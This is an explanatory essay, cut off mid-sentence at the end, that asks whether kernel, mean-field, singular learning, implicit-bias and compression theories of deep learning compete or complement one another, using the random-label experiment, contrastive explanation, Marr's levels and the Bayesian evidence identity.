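# Are theories of neural network learning rivals or complementary descriptions?

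## Five theories of learning and the puzzle they address

Deep learning theory tries to explain how artificial neural networks learn from data and why they often do well on data they were not trained on. The field has no single accepted framework. Much of the work belongs to five families: kernel theory, mean-field theory, singular learning theory, implicit-bias theory and compression theory. They start from different mathematical objects, and researchers disagree about whether they compete. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, touch on all five and regard the main perspectives in the field as "essentially all complementary". Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, are more guarded. They set out to clarify how "apparently competing narratives relate or diverge", which leaves room for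 some real conflict.

### Networks and training

A neural network is a function f(x; θ). The input x might be the pixel values of a photograph, and the output might be a score for each of ten possible labels. The network's parameters θ, also called weights, are a long list of adjustable numbers. The network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry of the result. Each entry is a neuron, and the number of neurons in a layer is the layer's width. The values that the inner ("hidden") layers compute from an input are the network's features.

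Training needs a set of n examples, each pairing an input with its correct label, and a loss L(θ), which measures how badly the network's outputs match those labels. Gradient descent starts from random parameters θ₀ and repeatedly takes a small step downhill:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate η sets the step size. Engineers mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time.

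A low training loss matters to users only if it leads to low error on new cases. Researchers estimate that error by the test error, the share of mistakes on examples they held back from training. Generalization means good performance on new data, and the generalization gap is the difference between test error and training error. An overparameterized network has more parameters than it needs to fit the training data. It therefore has many interpolating solutions, settings of θ that fit every training example, and their predictions can differ on almost all other inputs.

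Some of the theories replace the single θ with a probability distribution over parameters. This distribution is called the prior before the training data are taken into account and the posterior afterwards. Bayes' rule computes the posterior by multiplying the prior weight of each θ by the probability that θ gives to the training data, then dividing by the marginal likelihood, which is the average of that probability over the prior. A Bayesian learner predicts by averaging over the whole posterior, whereas gradient descent ends at one point. A large region of fairly good parameters can carry more posterior weight than a tiny region of slightly better ones, so volume affects a Bayesian learner's predictions in a way that it need not affect gradient descent.

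### The puzzle of random labels

The classical account of generalization rests on the capacity of a model class, meaning how flexibly its models can fit arbitrary data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain the reasoning for philosophers in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. If the class has low capacity and the sample is large enough, training error is close to true error for every model in the class at once. Statisticians call this property uniform convergence. The generalization gap is therefore small whichever model the algorithm picks.

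Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that this account does not cover the networks people were using. They trained a small version of the image-recognition network Inception on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 training images in ten classes. The network had 1,649,402 parameters, about 33 for each training image. They trained it on the true labels, and then trained it again with every label replaced by a random one, without retuning the training settings.

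Both runs reached 100% accuracy on the training set. The network classified 85.75% of the test images correctly after training on the true labels, and 9.78%, no better than chance, after training on random labels. Training on random labels took longer, but only by a small constant factor. The networks could fit the training set even when the researchers replaced the images with random noise. On ImageNet, with nearly 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network trained on random labels reached 95.20% accuracy on the training set and 0.11% on the test set. The same network, trained on true labels under the same conditions, classified 59.80% of the test images correctly.

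A bound based on capacity cannot explain the difference between the two CIFAR-10 runs, because it depends on the set of models and the number of examples, not on the labels. The same bound therefore applies to both runs. In the random-label run, the gap between training and test error was about 90 percentage points, so a valid bound must be at least that large. That makes it useless for the true-label run, where the gap was 14 points. Rademacher complexity, a common measure of capacity, reflects how well the best model in a class can match random labels, so it is near its maximum for these networks.

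In the experiment, SGD itself found the solutions that fit the noise, so, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, one cannot reply that SGD reaches only a small, simple subset of the models that the architecture can express. Bounds based on uniform stability, which measures how much a trained model changes when one example changes, also fail, because uniform stability is a property of the algorithm and does not depend on the labels. Regularizers, techniques that discourage complicated solutions, did not explain much either. Test accuracy was already good at 85.75%, and two regularizers together (weight decay and random cropping of the images) improved it to 89.05%.

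Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions. For the cropped CIFAR-10 images, that is roughly 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network. The puzzle is why networks with many more weights than they need to memorize their training data still generalize to new data.

The classical theorems are still true, but, as Sterkenburg and colleagues stress, their conditions do not hold here. Low capacity is necessary for a guarantee that covers every possible source of data, and a network can do well on photographs without any such guarantee. The argument also does not affect bounds that depend on the labels or on the particular model that training produced. The essay *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, which treats the experiment as the end of an era, limits its conclusion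 in the same way. An explanation has to use something besides the model class, such as the training procedure, the data, the prior or the shape of the loss. The five theories differ in which of these they use.

### The five theories

**Kernel theory** describes the function that a network computes and how that function changes during training. Its founding paper is Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. A kernel is a similarity function between inputs, and the neural tangent kernel (NTK) is

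K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀),

with gradients taken over the parameters. Two inputs count as similar if the same small changes in the parameters move the network's outputs on both. A training step that corrects the output on x then shifts the output on x′ too, in proportion to K. The main assumption is infinite width, with a particular scaling of the weights. Under that assumption Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel stays constant throughout training, so that the network acts as a linear model with fixed features. This is the kernel regime. The typical output is an explicit formula for the trained function, from which statisticians derive rates at which test error falls as the data grow. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, review many such rates, and also the theory's main weakness: with a fixed kernel there is no learning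 of features, which many researchers consider the source of neural networks' advantage.

**Mean-field theory** describes the population of neurons. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, studied networks of the form

f(x; θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ σ(x; θᵢ),

where θᵢ holds the weights of neuron i. The output is an average over N neurons, so it depends only on how the neurons are distributed, much as the pressure of a gas does not depend on which molecule is where. The question is how this distribution moves under SGD and whether it arrives at a low error. The main assumption is again infinite width, in the mean-field limit, which allows the features to change substantially (the feature-learning regime). The output is a differential equation for the moving distribution. In one check Mei and colleagues trained 800 neurons to tell apart two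 clouds of points with the same centre but different spreads, in 40 dimensions, and the distribution of the weights closely followed the equation.

Their analysis also assumes that training uses each example at most once. The equation therefore tracks the error on fresh data directly, and the gap that Zhang and colleagues measured does not arise. According to *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (2025), whether large networks in general reach a global minimum "remains poorly understood", and most of the progress has been on two-layer networks.

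**Singular learning theory**, which goes back to the statistician Sumio Watanabe, describes the geometry of the loss around its lowest points. The question is how well a Bayesian learner predicts, and which regions of parameter space its posterior favours. The central quantity is the learning coefficient λ. If V(ε) is the prior volume of the parameters whose loss lies within ε of the optimum, then for small ε, and up to a logarithmic factor,

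V(ε) ∝ ε^λ.

A small λ means that many parameter settings are near-optimal. Levine (2026) gives a toy example in *Math for AI safety*. The loss w² has one parameter and λ = 1/2, while an ordinary bowl-shaped loss with two parameters has λ = 1. The loss a²b² also has two parameters, but its λ is still 1/2 because it is zero along both axes, so far more settings are near-optimal. Neural networks resemble this last case, since many different weight settings compute the same function.

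The theory assumes that the learner is Bayesian, that the model can represent the truth exactly, and that the number of examples, n, grows without limit while the model stays the same size. Its typical result is an expected prediction error of about λ/n, where classical statistics would use half the number of parameters in place of λ. Whether the geometry also predicts what gradient descent selects is, in Levine's words, "a central open question".

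**Implicit-bias theory** describes the optimizer, and asks which of the many interpolating solutions it reaches. An implicit bias is a training algorithm's tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. The standard example, which Zhang and colleagues include in their paper, is a linear model with more weights than examples. Started from zero, SGD that fits the data exactly ends at the solution of

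minimize ‖w‖ subject to Xw = y,

where the rows of X are the training inputs, y holds the labels and ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Nobody asked the algorithm for short weight vectors; the preference is a by-product of how it moves. To get results this sharp, theorists usually assume a simplified model (linear, or a deep network without its nonlinear functions), very small steps and a convenient starting point. The output is a statement of what the optimizer minimizes among the solutions that fit.

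Such a statement is not enough to predict test error. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues found that preprocessing the images raised the norm of the minimum-norm solution from about 220 to 390, while test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%. We also need an account of why the preferred solutions suit the data, which Sterkenburg and colleagues argue is still missing from the usual explanations.

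**Compression theory** treats a trained network as a message. The question is how few bits suffice to encode the model, together with whatever it gets wrong about the data, and what a short encoding guarantees about new cases. The total number of bits is the description length. In the simplest version, if a model takes L bits to encode, then with probability at least 1 − δ

test error ≤ training error + √[(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

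where "test error" means the true error on fresh data. The assumptions are that the examples come independently from one source and that the code was fixed before anyone saw them. The output is an upper bound on error. PAC-Bayes bounds are a refinement in which the distance between the learned distribution over parameters and a prior takes the place of L.

The CIFAR-10 experiment shows why the argument against capacity does not apply to this kind of bound. With 50,000 images, a network that fits the training set perfectly gets a guarantee better than chance only if L is below about 117,000 bits, or just 0.07 bits for each parameter of the small Inception. A network that has memorized 50,000 random labels can almost never meet this condition, because the labels alone amount to some 166,000 bits. A network trained on true labels might meet it, so the bound can distinguish between the two. Researchers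 have obtained PAC-Bayes compression bounds for trained networks that do guarantee something. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that these are tight only when the models that fit the data happen to compress well under the chosen prior, so part of the explanation rests on an assumption about the data.

| Theory | Object | Question | Main simplifying assumption | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
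| Kernel | The function the network computes | How does it change during training? | Infinite width, features fixed | Formula for the trained function; error rates |
| Mean-field | The distribution of neurons | How does it move under SGD? | Infinite width, features free to change | Differential equation for the distribution |
| Singular learning | The loss near its minimum, and the posterior | How well does a Bayesian learner predict, and which regions does it favour? | Bayesian learner, unlimited data | Learning coefficient λ; expected error |
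| Implicit-bias | The optimizer's path and end point | Which interpolating solution does it reach? | Simplified model, small steps, chosen start | The quantity that the optimizer minimizes |
| Compression | An encoding of model and data | How few bits suffice, and what follows for new data? | Code or prior fixed in advance | Upper bound on test error |

### Three checks for rivalry

Rival theories give incompatible answers to the same question about the same system. Complementary theories can all be true of one system because they answer different questions about it or describe different aspects of it. Three checks help to tell whether any two claims are rival or complementary.

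1. Do both claims concern the same system, with the same architecture, scaling of the weights, data and training procedure?
2. Do they concern the same quantity, such as the test error or the distance that the weights travel?
3. Are the answers incompatible? A guarantee that the error is at most 40% does not clash with a prediction that it will be 25%.

Two claims are rivals only if the answer to each of the three checks is yes. If they concern the same system but different quantities, they are complementary. If the answer to the first check is no, the claims don't conflict either, but calling them complementary would be misleading because each is about a different network.

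Kernel theorists proved that the hidden features of a very wide network barely change during training, while mean-field theorists proved that they can change a great deal. No single network could satisfy both claims, but the claims don't conflict because they describe networks that are scaled differently. In the kernel limit, theorists divide the summed output of the N neurons by √N. In the mean-field limit they divide it by N, so the weights must move further to produce the same change in output. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent Training for Two-layer ReLU-networks* (2020) also separates the two, describing "classical" networks as having linearized dynamics and "mean field" networks as evolving in a "truly non-linear" way.

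The two claims become rivals when they are applied to the same network. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate a network of three neurons on two-dimensional inputs. They vary only a factor α that multiplies the output. With α = 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the directions of the three target neurons, as one would expect from mean-field theory. With α = 30, the weights hardly moved although the loss still fell, which fits the kernel description. If two researchers disagreed about whether this network's features change at a given α, they would disagree about the same quantity in the same system, and they could settle the matter by measuring the weights before and after training.

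## The view that the theories answer different questions

Simon and colleagues call the main approaches complementary largely on the grounds that each answers a different question. They add the condition that each approach either seeks a "mechanics" of training or would benefit from one. By a mechanics they mean a mathematical theory that starts from the equations of training and predicts coarse averages, such as a network's performance on new data, precisely enough to test by experiment.

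Researchers who take the statistical approach ask how training selects a good function from the enormous class a network can express, and why simple gradient methods are enough to do it. Their current answers are that training has an implicit bias towards simple functions, and that a very large number of parameters makes the search easy. Simon and colleagues accept both answers but also want to know how the bias arises in real networks. They treat the information-theoretic approach, which includes compression theory, in much the same way. They think learning is probably some form of compression, but that researchers still have to show how the architecture and the training steps carry it out. In both cases, one theory describes a result and the other describes the process behind it. It can be true both that a network has found a short description of its data and that gradient descent found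 it by a particular series of steps.

Simon and colleagues treat singular learning theory differently. They describe it as a Bayesian approach in which training is a series of phase transitions, sudden changes that depend on the geometry of the loss. They say its researchers share their goal but use different tools, and they expect the two groups to borrow from each other. That may well happen, but theories with a shared goal can still contradict each other. If the two groups predict that a network will acquire some ability at different training steps, at most one of them is right. The case for calling these approaches complementary therefore rests on expected cooperation rather than on a difference in the questions they answer. Simon and colleagues count kernel theory and mean-field theory as parts of the mechanics rather than as neighbouring approaches, so their claim leaves open how those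 two theories relate to each other.

Lawrence Chan (2026) makes a similar point about mean-field theory in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He writes that it and the older puzzles about generalization, including the random-label experiment, concern "very different questions in very different regimes". He means this partly as a criticism, because he thinks mean-field work has done nothing to solve the random-label puzzle. He does credit it with a practical success, a method for tuning the learning rate and similar settings on a small network and reusing them on a large one. The two bodies of work don't conflict, but only because mean-field theory doesn't explain the random-label result. Days earlier, in *Quick Paper Review*, Chan had made a related complaint about Simon and colleagues' programme, which in his view covers important aspects of deep learning but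 isn't a theory of the whole.

### Why this rather than that?

The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen offered a more exact way to distinguish two questions. He proposed in 1980 that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that a why-question is incomplete until we know the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* illustrates this with the question "Why is this conductor warped?" This could mean why this conductor is warped rather than that one, or why it is now warped rather than straight as before. Comparing the two conductors might answer the first question but not the second.

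On van Fraassen's account a why-question has three parts: the fact to explain (P), a set of alternatives to it (the contrast class X), and the kind of information that would count as relevant, such as causes or functions. An answer A has the form

P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A.

P and A have to be true, and the other members of X have to be false. A also has to favour P over them and compare well with other answers to the same question.

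Suppose a network has learned from 50,000 labelled photographs to recognize ten kinds of object. It labels every training photograph and most new ones correctly. "Why does it work?" could mean any of the following more specific questions, each of which calls for a different theory.

1. Why did a training step on one photograph of a tabby raise the "cat" score of a second tabby, rather than leave it unchanged? A kernel theorist answers that the tangent kernel between the two photographs is large, so the weight changes that correct the first output also move the second.
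2. Why do many hidden neurons now respond to the same few patterns, rather than to the random ones they started with? Mean-field theory describes how the gradient pushes on every neuron and carries the whole population towards patterns that reduce the loss.
3. Why would a Bayesian learner with this architecture favour one region of parameters over another that fits the photographs equally well? In singular learning theory the reason is a smaller learning coefficient λ. The posterior weighs a region roughly by the volume of parameters whose loss lies within 1/n of the best. Since that volume scales as (1/n)^λ, a difference of 1 in λ shifts the odds by a factor of about 50,000.
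4. Why did training end at this interpolating solution, rather than at one with larger weights? Implicit-bias theory has an exact answer for linear models. Every gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so a run that starts from zero never adds weight in a direction that no training input uses. The other interpolating solutions all contain some of this useless weight, which makes them longer.
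5. Why can a user count on an error rate of at most 37%, when the same network trained on random labels would come with no useful guarantee? Compression theory points to the length of the code. If the trained network fits into 20,000 bits, the simple bound for compressed models gives 37% with 95% confidence.

The questions differ because each holds fixed something that another varies. The fifth question compares two sets of labels under the same architecture and training procedure, while the fourth compares solutions for the same labels. An implicit-bias theory that explains why the weights are small does not thereby explain why the true labels allowed a short code, and it does not contradict a compression theory that does.

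Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen's account puts no limit on what counts as relevant. An astrologer could define a relation of "astral influence" and then explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the planets. A defender can reply that current science determines which relations are acceptable, and that astral influence is not one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, however, that this reply gives little guidance when scientists disagree about whether a theory explains something.

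Deep learning theorists are often in that position. In the comments on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, one commenter suggests that singular learning theory already explains why SGD generalizes. On this account, simpler hypotheses fill more of the parameter space, so SGD finds them first. Others object that the theory is about Bayesian learning, not SGD. One of them, who is sympathetic to the theory, adds that even if someone closed this gap, showing that good generalization is possible would not explain why it happens.

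One question is why a very large model can generalize at all, rather than being bound to fail. Another is why a particular SGD run generalized, rather than ending at a solution that fits the training data but fails on new cases. Singular learning theory has an answer to the first, at least for Bayesian learners, but so far only a promising idea about the second. Much of the disagreement between the commenters disappears once these questions are separated.

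But choosing a contrast only settles which fact needs explaining. Two theorists can still give competing answers to the same contrastive question, and van Fraassen's rules allow for this. One answer can "screen off" another, which means the second becomes irrelevant once we know the first. Suppose the volumes of the different regions predicted how often training ends at a good solution, and knowing the details of the optimizer didn't improve the prediction. Volume would then screen off the optimizer, and the explanation based on volume would be better than one based on the optimizer's bias toward certain solutions.

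### Marr's three levels

Another way to separate the theories is by level of analysis. The neuroscientist David Marr argued in 1982 that fully understanding any information-processing system requires three kinds of description. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs and the steps it takes to turn one into the other. The implementation level covers the physical medium. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) use the example of a cash register, which performs addition, may do so by adding decimal digits from the right and carrying, and may be made of gears or silicon. A description of the gears and a description of the arithmetic can both be correct because they answer different questions about the same machine.

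In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) applied the scheme to machine learning because they thought researchers in heated debates were often talking past each other. One of their examples is the Deep Q-Network, a system that learned to play Atari games. A critic might complain that it does not really know what the paddle in the game Breakout is. At the computational level, this means the system has the wrong goal, since it learns to score points rather than to discover objects. At the implementation level, it means this type of network is badly suited to representing objects. A defender who answers one complaint when the critic meant the other has not addressed the criticism.

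Simon and colleagues compare deep learning research to physics, biology and psychology, and suggest in a footnote that these three correspond roughly to Marr's levels. By "biology" they mean mechanistic interpretability, the study of which features and internal procedures a trained network uses.

| Marr's level | Cash register | Learning process (Hamrick and Mohamed) | Trained system (Simon and colleagues) |
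|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | Addition | Choose actions that maximize reward | "Psychology": capabilities, personality, goals |
| Algorithmic | Add digits and carry | Q-learning, a rule for estimating future reward | "Biology": features and circuits |
| Implementation | Gears or silicon | Network architecture, optimizer, settings | "Physics": the mechanics of training |

The two schemes share Marr's terms but apply them to different things. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, point out that Hamrick and Mohamed analyse the process of learning, which is separate from what the finished network represents and which procedure it has learned. Simon and colleagues' upper two levels describe the finished network. Their bottom level fits Marr's less well, because it covers how training produces the network rather than the medium in which the network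 runs. Hamrick and Mohamed mention a proposal by Tomaso Poggio, who worked with Marr, to make learning a separate level, which would resolve this mismatch.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) also applies the levels to finished systems. In one example, GPT-4, an older language model, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29. The paper attributes the gap to the model having learned to predict text, in which 30 presumably appears more often than 29. This explanation uses a single level, since it refers only to the task. An account of the circuits that do the counting, or of how those circuits formed, could also be correct without contradicting it.

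The levels separate the five theories of learning better in some schemes than in others. If we apply the levels to the learning process, singular learning theory and compression theory describe what an ideal learner would compute from the data, implicit-bias theory describes the procedure that training follows, and kernel and mean-field theory describe how wide layers of neurons carry out that procedure. Simon and colleagues' scheme, however, hardly separates the five. Kernel, mean-field and implicit-bias theory all belong to its bottom level, the mechanics of training, and the other two are attempts to find such a mechanics or depend on one.

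### Objections and replies

Even on the more favourable scheme, kernel and mean-field theory are at the same level, so a difference in level cannot reconcile them. Treating them as answers to different contrastive questions doesn't reconcile them either. Under van Fraassen's rules, a why-question arises only if the fact in question is true and its alternatives are false. "Why did the features stay almost fixed, rather than change?" and "Why did they change, rather than stay fixed?" therefore cannot both arise for the same network. Defenders can reply that the two theories hold under different conditions. This is a good reply, but it gives up the claim that the theories differ in the questions they answer.

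They can save part of the claim. We can compute a tangent kernel at any moment of any network's training, although in the mean-field limit it changes during training. We can therefore use the kernel to answer the question about the two tabbies in both limits, as long as we use the current kernel and not the initial one. In the mean-field limit, however, we lose the explicit formula for the trained function, because that formula needs a constant kernel.

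Psychologists had a similar argument in the 1980s. David Rumelhart and James McClelland had proposed a model in which many units jointly store each memory. Donald Broadbent answered that this was a claim about implementation, so it did not compete with psychological theories of memory. Rumelhart and McClelland (1985), in *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent*, replied that their model specified representations and procedures, just as the established models did, and so competed with them on the algorithmic level. Broadbent had also argued that both kinds of model could compute the same functions, but Rumelhart and McClelland thought this far too weak a form of equivalence. Two sorting methods can produce the same list, but one may take exponentially more time as the list grows while the other stays fast.

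The same caution applies to theories of learning, because a theory can change levels when researchers use it to explain more. When singular learning theory describes only an ideal Bayesian learner, it does not compete with implicit-bias theory. Using it to predict which solution SGD will reach moves it to the algorithmic level, where the two theories can make incompatible predictions.

Claims on different levels can contradict each other too. Rumelhart and McClelland give the example of an algorithm that stores more separate events than the brain has synapses. The number of synapses is a fact about the medium, but it counts against a claim about the procedure. Similarly, suppose a compression theorist guarantees that the image classifier's error is at most 37%, and a kernel theorist's formula predicts 45%. The guarantee is about what a user can rely on and the prediction is about what will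 happen, but they cannot both be right unless this is one of the 5% of cases in which the guarantee is allowed to fail. Theories that answer different questions can safely be called complementary only if the consequences of their answers are consistent.

Defenders can accept this and keep most of their view. Theories can be complementary without being independent, and Love (2015) notes that Marr himself hoped scientists would eventually reconcile the findings from different levels. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) likewise hold that the details of the medium constrain both the function and the algorithm. On this reading, a conflict between theories at different levels shows that somebody has made a mistake, and catching such mistakes is a good reason to have theories at several levels.

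It is less clear how closely the levels have to match. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that an algorithm might have to reproduce the ideal function exactly, or might only approximate it because resources are limited. If approximation is enough, a defender can treat the Bayesian learner as the ideal and SGD as an approximation of it. Small discrepancies between them then don't count against the view. But unless the defender says beforehand how close the approximation should be, large discrepancies wouldn't count against it either, and the view would be untestable.

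The sympathetic commenter under Chan's essay partly does this by predicting that the posterior's weighting of different regions will determine the statistics of SGD runs "to a significant degree". That phrase is vague, but researchers could test a sharper version by training many copies of a small network, recording the region where each run ends, and comparing the frequencies with the posterior.

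Ku and colleagues raise the problem that neural networks blur the line between the algorithm and implementation levels. An ordinary program gives the same results on different chips, so its author can ignore the hardware. Hamrick and Mohamed's scheme puts a network's architecture, which includes its width, on the implementation level. But width can't be ignored in the same way, because it and the scaling of the weights together help determine whether the features change during training, and so which function the network ends up computing.

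Hamrick and Mohamed's own cases also show that a component can change levels. The convolutional network, a type of network suited to images, belongs to the implementation level when they analyse the whole game-playing system, and to the algorithmic level when they analyse only its vision component. They see this flexibility as useful, and they welcome disagreement about where a method belongs because it exposes hidden assumptions. This is a fair defence of the levels as an aid to discussion, but it gives less support to the claim that the theories are compatible, because a difference in level means little if it depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. Contrastive questions avoid this difficulty because they require only a network, a fact about it, and the alternatives to that fact.

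## The view that some of the theories are mathematically the same

A stronger claim than compatibility is that some of the theories compute the same quantity. If so, they must give the same value for it, even if they differ in other ways. The claim covers Bayesian model comparison, compression theory and PAC-Bayes bounds, and more recent work extends it to singular learning theory. It is based on an identity that can be derived from Bayes' rule in a few lines.

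### The identity

Suppose a model with parameters θ gives the training labels the probability P(data | θ). Its log-loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. If L(θ) is the average log-loss per example, the total over n examples is nL(θ) = −ln P(data | θ), measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Engineers train most classifiers and language models on this loss. Write p for the prior, q for the posterior and Z for the marginal likelihood. Bayes' rule is then

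q(θ) = p(θ) e^(−nL(θ)) / Z.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

−ln Z = nL(θ) + ln[q(θ)/p(θ)].

The left side does not contain θ, so the right side has the same value for every θ. Averaging it over the posterior gives the identity:

−ln Z = E_q[nL(θ)] + KL(q‖p).

E_q means the average under q. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, E_q[ln(q/p)], which is zero when the posterior equals the prior and grows as the posterior moves away from it.

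A model with only three possible hypotheses shows the arithmetic.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Total log-loss (nats) | Prior × e^(−loss) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 3 | 0.025 | 0.165 |
| B | 1/4 | 1 | 0.092 | 0.610 |
| C | 1/4 | 2 | 0.034 | 0.225 |

The fourth column adds up to Z ≈ 0.151, so −ln Z ≈ 1.89. The average loss under the posterior (1.55) plus the divergence from the prior (0.34) is also 1.89.

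No other way of spreading weight over the hypotheses gives a smaller total. Keeping the prior weights gives 2.25 + 0 = 2.25, and putting all the weight on B gives 1 + ln 4 ≈ 2.39. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, proves the general result, which goes back to Monroe Donsker and S. R. S. Varadhan. For any distribution r over parameters,

E_r[nL(θ)] + KL(r‖p) = −ln Z + KL(r‖q).

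The last term is never negative, and it is zero only if r is the posterior.

### One number in three theories

Bayesian statisticians call Z the evidence for a model, or its marginal likelihood. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) compares a straight line through the origin with a polynomial of degree 100, on data that lie on such a line. Both models can fit the data perfectly, but the polynomial model spreads its prior probability over a huge range of other datasets, so its Z for this one is much lower. The marginal likelihood therefore favours the most constrained model that is consistent with the data, without a separate rule favouring simplicity.

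A compression theorist can treat the same number as a message length. The best code for a probability distribution uses about −log₂ P bits for an outcome of probability P, so the data in the example take 1.89 nats, or 2.73 bits. A more obvious scheme is a two-part code, in which the sender first names a hypothesis and then uses it to encode the data. Naming B takes ln 4 nats and encoding the data takes 1 more, for a total of 2.39 nats, or 3.44 bits.

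Bits-back coding accounts for the difference. The sender picks a hypothesis from the posterior, using the bits of a second message as the source of randomness. The receiver decodes the data, works out the posterior, and recovers the second message from the sender's choice. After subtracting the recovered bits, the average length needed to name a hypothesis is KL(q‖p), which is 0.34 nats here.

The Bayesian code is only one of several that compression theorists use. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, list five others, including the two-part code, a code with the best worst-case performance, and the prequential code, which encodes each example using a model fitted to the examples before it. For well-behaved models with k parameters and n examples, these codes have approximately the same length, which is the log-loss of the best-fitting parameters, plus (k/2)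 ln n, plus a term that stays bounded as n grows. One of them, the switch distribution, is noticeably shorter on some data. So "description length" is exactly the Bayesian evidence only under the Bayesian code, and approximately so under most of the others.

The link to PAC-Bayes bounds is due mainly to Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*. They started from a bound by Olivier Catoni, which guarantees that the average true loss under a distribution r is below a certain value with probability 1 − δ. That value depends on r only through E_r[nL] + KL(r‖p), and it rises with this sum. The posterior therefore gives the lowest guarantee, and the identity turns the sum into −ln Z. If the log-loss always lies between a and b, the result is

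E_q[true loss] ≤ a + (b − a)/(1 − e^(a−b)) × [1 − e^a (Zδ)^(1/n)].

The prior with the largest marginal likelihood gives the smallest bound. Germain and colleagues see this as a new justification for the Bayesian preference for simple models, which requires only that the examples be drawn independently from the same distribution.

### Singular learning theory and the free energy

Watanabe's name for −ln Z is the free energy, F. His main theorem, as Levine states it, describes how F grows with the number of examples:

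F = nL₀ + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a bounded random term.

L₀ is the average log-loss of the true distribution on the sample, λ is the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. For most purposes F ≈ nL + λ ln n is enough.

The λ ln n term comes from the prior volume of the parameters with near-minimal loss. A parameter whose loss is ε above the minimum contributes to Z with a weight of e^(−nε), which is tiny once ε is well above 1/n. Z is therefore roughly e^(−nL₀) times the prior volume of the parameters whose loss is within 1/n of the minimum. By the definition of λ, this volume shrinks as n^(−λ), so −ln Z is roughly nL₀ + λ ln n. In the identity, the λ ln n term is part of the divergence between the posterior and the prior, which is about λ ln n because the posterior occupies a region whose prior volume is about n^(−λ).

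In a regular model, where the loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum, n examples determine each of the d parameters to within about 1/√n. Each parameter then contributes ½ ln n, so λ = d/2. In a neural network, λ is at most d/2 and often much less. For example, when all the weights out of a neuron are zero, the weights into it can take any values without changing the network's output. The multiplicity m is a smaller correction. The loss a²b² has λ = 1/2 and m = 2, because its near-optimal volume is larger than √ε by a factor of ln(1/ε).

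Algebraic geometers can compute λ exactly for small models using resolution of singularities. For large networks, researchers estimate a local learning coefficient, which describes the region around the solution that training reached. They vary the weights randomly near that solution, favouring low loss, and measure the average rise in loss. If they weaken the influence of the data by a factor of ln n, the total loss rises by about λ ln n, so dividing by ln n gives an estimate of λ.

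Now suppose that a network has two solutions in separate regions of parameter space. The accurate one has a loss that is lower by 0.005 nats per example, but the simple one has a λ that is lower by 40. The difference in free energy is

F(accurate) − F(simple) ≈ −0.005n + 40 ln n.

With 50,000 examples this is +183 nats, so nearly all of the posterior is on the simple solution. With 100,000 it is −39 nats, and the odds are more than 10¹⁷ to one in favour of the accurate solution. The posterior switches between them where n = 8,000 ln n, at about n = 91,000. Each nat in the terms the formula omits would move the switch by about 220 examples. Levine states the local version of the theorem for regions that all fit the truth exactly, so applying it to a slightly worse region requires a further assumption. The switch also happens as the number of examples grows, which is different from training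 for more steps.

### Compressing language models

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connected λ to description length directly. They proved that there is a two-part code whose length exceeds that of the ideal code, the one based on the true distribution, by

λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a bounded term.

These are the terms in Watanabe's expansion, but Urdshals and colleagues obtained them by constructing a code. The sender and receiver share a network architecture and agree in advance on a finite list of distributions, chosen so that every distribution the network can express is within ε of some entry. They give short codewords to entries that fill a large volume of parameter space. The sender transmits the codeword for the entry closest to the best fit, then uses that entry to encode the data. If the whole parameter space has volume 1 and the entry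 fills volume V(ε), its codeword has length ln(1/V(ε)). A finer list encodes the data better, but its entries fill smaller volumes and so have longer codewords. The best compromise is ε proportional to 1/n, and since V(ε) shrinks as ε^λ, the codeword then has length about λ ln n.

The proof assumes that the network can represent the true distribution exactly, that the examples are independent, and that every distribution in the model gives each outcome at least some minimum probability.

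Urdshals and colleagues also gave a less formal argument about quantization, a practical form of compression that rounds every weight to one of a limited number of levels. Rounding does little harm as long as the rounded weights stay inside the region of low loss. If that region is large, a coarse grid is enough. With d weights and a tolerated rise in loss of ε, their estimate is

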